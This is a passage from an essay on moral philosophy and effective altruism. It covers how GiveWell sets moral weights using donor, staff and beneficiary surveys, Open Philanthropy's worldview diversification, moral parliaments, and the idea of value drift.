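Bernard Williams's best-known argument from integrity, published in 1973, is also about a career. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague could get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably do the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian should tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this advice treats George's opposition as just one more thing to weigh, when it is one of the commitments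 he has built his life on.

The same complaint applies to the wide approach. If the woman counts her concern for strangers as one set of preferences among thousands, she is treating it as a pollster treats one person's answers. She might accept feeling alienated in order to do more good, but Williams's argument is about more than discomfort. If she regarded all her values this way, including her wish to do good, she would have no reason to count anyone's preferences.

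This supports keeping some values, but it doesn't show which ones. The man who takes the job instead of George may have built his life on weapons research, and he has as much integrity as George. The woman's loyalty to her own commitments could also harm other people if those commitments are mistaken.

She has a more practical reason for some partiality, which an effective altruist can accept on impartial grounds. Most useful work takes years, and if she reconsidered her commitments every time she met a thoughtful person who rejected them, she might never finish law school. She can take disagreement seriously at certain points, such as before she chooses a career, and otherwise continue her work.

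George's case also suggests a difference between sharing a decision and carrying it out. A councillor may accept that other people's values should influence a vote, and accept the result when she loses. But it doesn't follow that she must personally lock the doors of a clinic she thinks the town should keep open. The wide approach is about whose preferences should count in a decision, so someone could accept it and still refuse to do certain things.

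### How GiveWell values a life

GiveWell, which recommends charities, has had to decide in practice whose values count. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its partner Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

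GiveWell uses "moral weights" to compare a charity that prevents malaria with one that gives people cash. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. For several years GiveWell's staff each proposed their own weights, and GiveWell used the median. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people living in places like those the charities serve.

IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two methods. In one, people imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would reduce this to 15. They said how much they would pay for the medicine, for themselves or for their child. The average for a young child was about $204, which implies a value for a life of roughly:

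$204 / 0.005 = $40,800

In the other method, people chose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six children's lives and give $1,000 each to five families, while another might save five children's lives and give $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers then raised the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch.

| | Doubling one person's consumption for a year | Preventing a death under five | Preventing a later death |
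|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 1 | 47 | 85 |
| Respondents, paying for medicine | 1 | 143 | 118 |
| Respondents, choosing programmes | 1 | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The respondents valued saving lives much more than the staff did and, unlike the staff, gave the highest value to saving young children. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) traces GiveWell's figure of 100 to the staff's 47 and a survey figure of 230, which is about the average of 143 and 318. GiveWell's figure for young children is therefore roughly double the staff's and a little under half of the respondents'.

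The two methods also collected different kinds of information. When someone decides what to pay for her child's medicine, her answer is mostly about her own life and family, whereas someone choosing programmes for a whole community is giving a view about what matters. GiveWell could use the first kind of answer to learn about people's welfare even if it gave no weight to their moral outlook.

In the second method, 38 percent of respondents always chose to save more children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Some said that life was sacred and couldn't be compared with money. GiveWell's staff wrote that how far to defer to such answers might depend on whether you agree with the moral framework behind them. Deferring on that basis would be the narrow approach. A blog post, *Beneficiary preferences*, asks what could justify adopting people's weights. If the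 reason is that they know their own lives better, it is unclear why that reason should extend to their views about the sanctity of life.

GiveWell also had reasons for caution that don't depend on anyone's moral views. Only about 34 percent of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk of death. However, IDinsight based its results for the medicine question on the 62 percent who showed a basic understanding of the numbers. In earlier trials, people offered only about twice as much for a vaccine when it became thirty times as effective. Discounting answers for such reasons is compatible with Independence. But GiveWell's staff admitted that they were very confused about how to answer these questions themselves, so the same reasons count to some extent against the staff's weights.

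### Donors, staff and a stand-in for the survey

In 2020 GiveWell wanted separate values for deaths at different ages, and asked about 70 of its largest donors. It then combined three sources:

- the donors' answers, with a weight of 60 percent;
- one staff member's weights, standing in for the whole staff, with 10 percent;
- the years of life lost by dying at each age, with 30 percent, partly as a stand-in for the survey in Kenya and Ghana.

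This mixture determined only how GiveWell compared deaths at different ages. GiveWell kept the earlier trade-off between lives and income, which the survey had influenced. But the answers from people in Kenya and Ghana had no direct weight in the comparison of ages. GiveWell (2020) explained that these answers were too erratic to use, since people appeared to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds, probably because so few had been asked about each age.

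The donors got the largest share partly because they were the only group to distinguish newborns from one-year-olds, which matters for many of the programmes GiveWell funds. But GiveWell also said it found the donors' curve the most plausible. Choosing a source because you find its answers plausible is a way of giving more weight to people who agree with you. GiveWell's minor reasons not to rely on the survey included a similar worry that the answers might rest on "opinions with which we fundamentally disagree".

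GiveWell (2025) currently gives preventing a death a weight of 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child of five to nine, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over eighty. Moral theory could change such figures as much as surveys do. The Happier Lives Institute calculated that saving a child under five was worth 154 doublings of consumption if death is bad because of the life it takes away. The figure was only 33 on a theory that also considers how strongly the child is connected to its future self, which makes the deaths of very young children less bad.

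Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* gives three methods equal weight. One is to defer to people living in extreme poverty and another is to defer to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so the survey in Kenya and Ghana may influence the result twice.

### What changed in 2025

GiveWell has never been satisfied with this system. In its 2025 blog post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, GiveWell acknowledged that its approach lacked a clear rationale and that some of its staff would choose very different weights. It publishes a tool that lets donors enter their own weights.

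In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to review recent research and try out better survey methods. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) puts the chance that GiveWell would pay for another full survey at 70 percent. If it did, GiveWell saw a 15 percent chance that the results would change the value it places on a young child's life relative to a doubling of consumption, then 116 to 1, by more than half.

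The pilots took place in Kenya and India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* found that giving people time to think, checking that they understood and rewarding honest answers didn't make their preferences more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that many people, when asked for their reasons, described moral commitments that don't allow such trades. IDinsight concluded that its 2019 method of asking what people would pay was still the best available, and understood that GiveWell was preparing to collect more data.

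People who won't put a price on a life are a problem for any average. If GiveWell takes them literally, they give a life infinite weight, and their answers alone determine the average. If it caps their answers or leaves them out, it rejects what they care most about.

GiveWell has also taken account of people who disagree with it in the other direction. Julie Faller of GiveWell said in a podcast recorded in June 2025 that programmes to raise incomes would now have to meet a lower standard, roughly as if income counted for twice as much. In GiveWell's example, doubling the weight on consumption would raise an income programme from 6 times as good as giving cash to 12 times as good. A life-saving programme would rise only from 10 to 12, because only part of its value comes from children growing up healthier and earning more. One of Faller's reasons was that people she respects in the field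 keep saying that GiveWell may be undervaluing income.

That is a fairly wide policy, since GiveWell is spending money according to weights it hasn't adopted. But the poor people it surveyed wanted it to give *more* weight to saving lives compared with income. GiveWell lowered the standard in response to colleagues, donors and some of its own staff.

### Who chooses the worldviews?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has the same problem on a larger scale. Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and no good if hens don't matter.

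Open Philanthropy decided to support several "worldviews" at once, a policy it calls worldview diversification. Besides the imagined agreement, Karnofsky had an argument from expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one is k times as good a guide as each of the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything behind the best one achieves 2k, while dividing the money equally achieves k + 9. Dividing it is better whenever:

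k < 9

In Karnofsky's example k is 5, so dividing the money achieves 14, compared with 10 for concentrating it. But the argument fails if one worldview is thousands of times better than the others, as the hen campaigns might be. It also requires a common scale, and Karnofsky doubted there was one.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* relies more on that doubt. Its four current worldviews concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving thinks there is plausibly no neutral way to decide between people who disagree about values, so it divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. Its own judgement still determines who gets what. Karnofsky acknowledged that choosing between worldviews means choosing "which sorts of people we most identify and sympathize with". A worldview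 on which only one nation's citizens matter gets no money, because nobody at Coefficient Giving finds it plausible.

The main donor also has a say. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding some smaller areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. A commenter on the forum post *An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds among them. Good Ventures later became willing to consider work on digital minds again. A wide approach would differ most from an ordinary one in these areas, because they have the strangest possible beneficiaries.

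Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that separate budgets can leave every worldview worse off than necessary. Suppose a health budget and an animal budget each have $100 a year. A dollar spent on animals helps 100 hens this year or 50 next year, and a dollar spent on health buys 1 unit of benefit this year or 2 next year. If each budget goes to its own cause every year, they help 15,000 hens and buy 300 units of health benefit. If both budgets go to animals this year and to health next year, they help 20,000 hens and buy 400 units. Sempere accepts that trading between budgets would solve this, but regards it as a patch on a flawed approach.

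### Seats in a moral parliament

A moral parliament makes such trading part of the method. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the idea in 2009 as a way to handle moral uncertainty. You imagine a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, and you do what the parliament would decide. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released an online tool based on this idea. Users assign delegates to worldviews, and the tool shows how the parliament would divide a budget between charitable projects.

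The result depends on the rules. Suppose the woman gives 60 delegates to effective altruism, 30 to the view that family comes first and 10 to her grandmother's religion. If the largest party decides everything, effective altruism gets the whole budget. If each party spends its own share, the religion gets a tenth. If the parties bargain, the religion's delegates might do better than that by conceding on issues they care little about. Rethink Priorities' tool lets users compare several such rules, but they still have to choose one.

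Delegates in the parliament count even if they don't share the woman's values. But she decides which worldviews get delegates, starting from a list that Rethink Priorities' staff drew up, and a view with no delegates has no influence under any of the rules. She would be taking the narrow approach when choosing delegates and something closer to the wide approach once they are chosen. If she then found that the religion's ten delegates were gaining more from the bargaining than she liked, she could reduce them to five without needing the delegates' agreement.

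### What counts as drift?

Effective altruists call what the woman fears would happen to her in finance "value drift". The term usually means losing your commitment to effective altruism, and people who use it are judging the change by their current values. The word "drift" also suggests that the change is unguided. Nobody uses it to describe a banker who reads a book by Peter Singer and starts giving away half her salary.

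There isn't much data on how often it happens. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who has founded several charities, looked back at 38 people he had known in the movement about five years earlier, and judged that more than half had left or become much less involved. Peter Hurford's analysis of the 2018 EA Survey of people in the movement was somewhat more encouraging, and suggested that roughly 60 percent stay for four or five years.

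Savoie's sample was small and consisted of his own acquaintances, and the survey can miss people who change their email address or get tired of questionnaires. More importantly, both measured involvement. People can leave the movement because they moved to a town with no local group and still give as much as before, or keep attending every conference after they stop caring. Neither source shows how people change in finance in particular, so the woman can use them only as a rough starting point for her own estimate.

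Even with perfect data, she wouldn't know which departures were mistakes. Some people who leave may be tired or greedy, and others may have found a good objection to effective altruism. To distinguish them, she would have to find out why they left and judge their reasons. If she counts every departure as drift, she assumes in advance that nobody could leave because they learned something.

This matters when she considers protecting herself. She might make a public pledge, live with other effective altruists or avoid colleagues who spend a lot. These precautions would help her resist temptation, but they would help her resist a good argument just as well.

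### Trying to please the future

Karnofsky has also tried to judge present values from a later standpoint. In *Future-Proof Ethics* (2022), he notes that many people in the past accepted slavery and other practices that now seem appalling, and that we are probably doing something similar. He wants an ethics that would still look good after much more moral progress. He thinks the best way to get one is to rely on a few systematic principles instead of trusting intuitions case by case. The principles he favours are a form of utilitarianism and concern for every being that can feel. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, held views on animals and homosexuality that were far ahead of his time.

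This is an attractive compromise for the woman. She would look for mistakes in her own values without giving equal weight to everyone who disagrees with her. She could ask which of her attitudes resemble those that people later gave up, for example because her attitudes are convenient for her or because their victims have no voice.

But Karnofsky means that she should adopt what people would think after real progress, not whatever they will believe in 2200. By then they might have been conquered by a cruel regime, or have become too comfortable to care about anyone else. So somebody has to say which changes count as progress. The fact that the banker will come later than the woman doesn't show that the banker will be wiser.

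Bentham may also look prescient because we now agree with him. The writer gwern has pointed out that moral concern has narrowed in some ways as well as widened. Many societies used to give great weight to the wishes of gods and dead ancestors, and a lot of their descendants give them none. Most effective altruists would say that those descendants learned that gods don't exist and that the dead can't be harmed, but a villager who believed otherwise might have called the change value drift.
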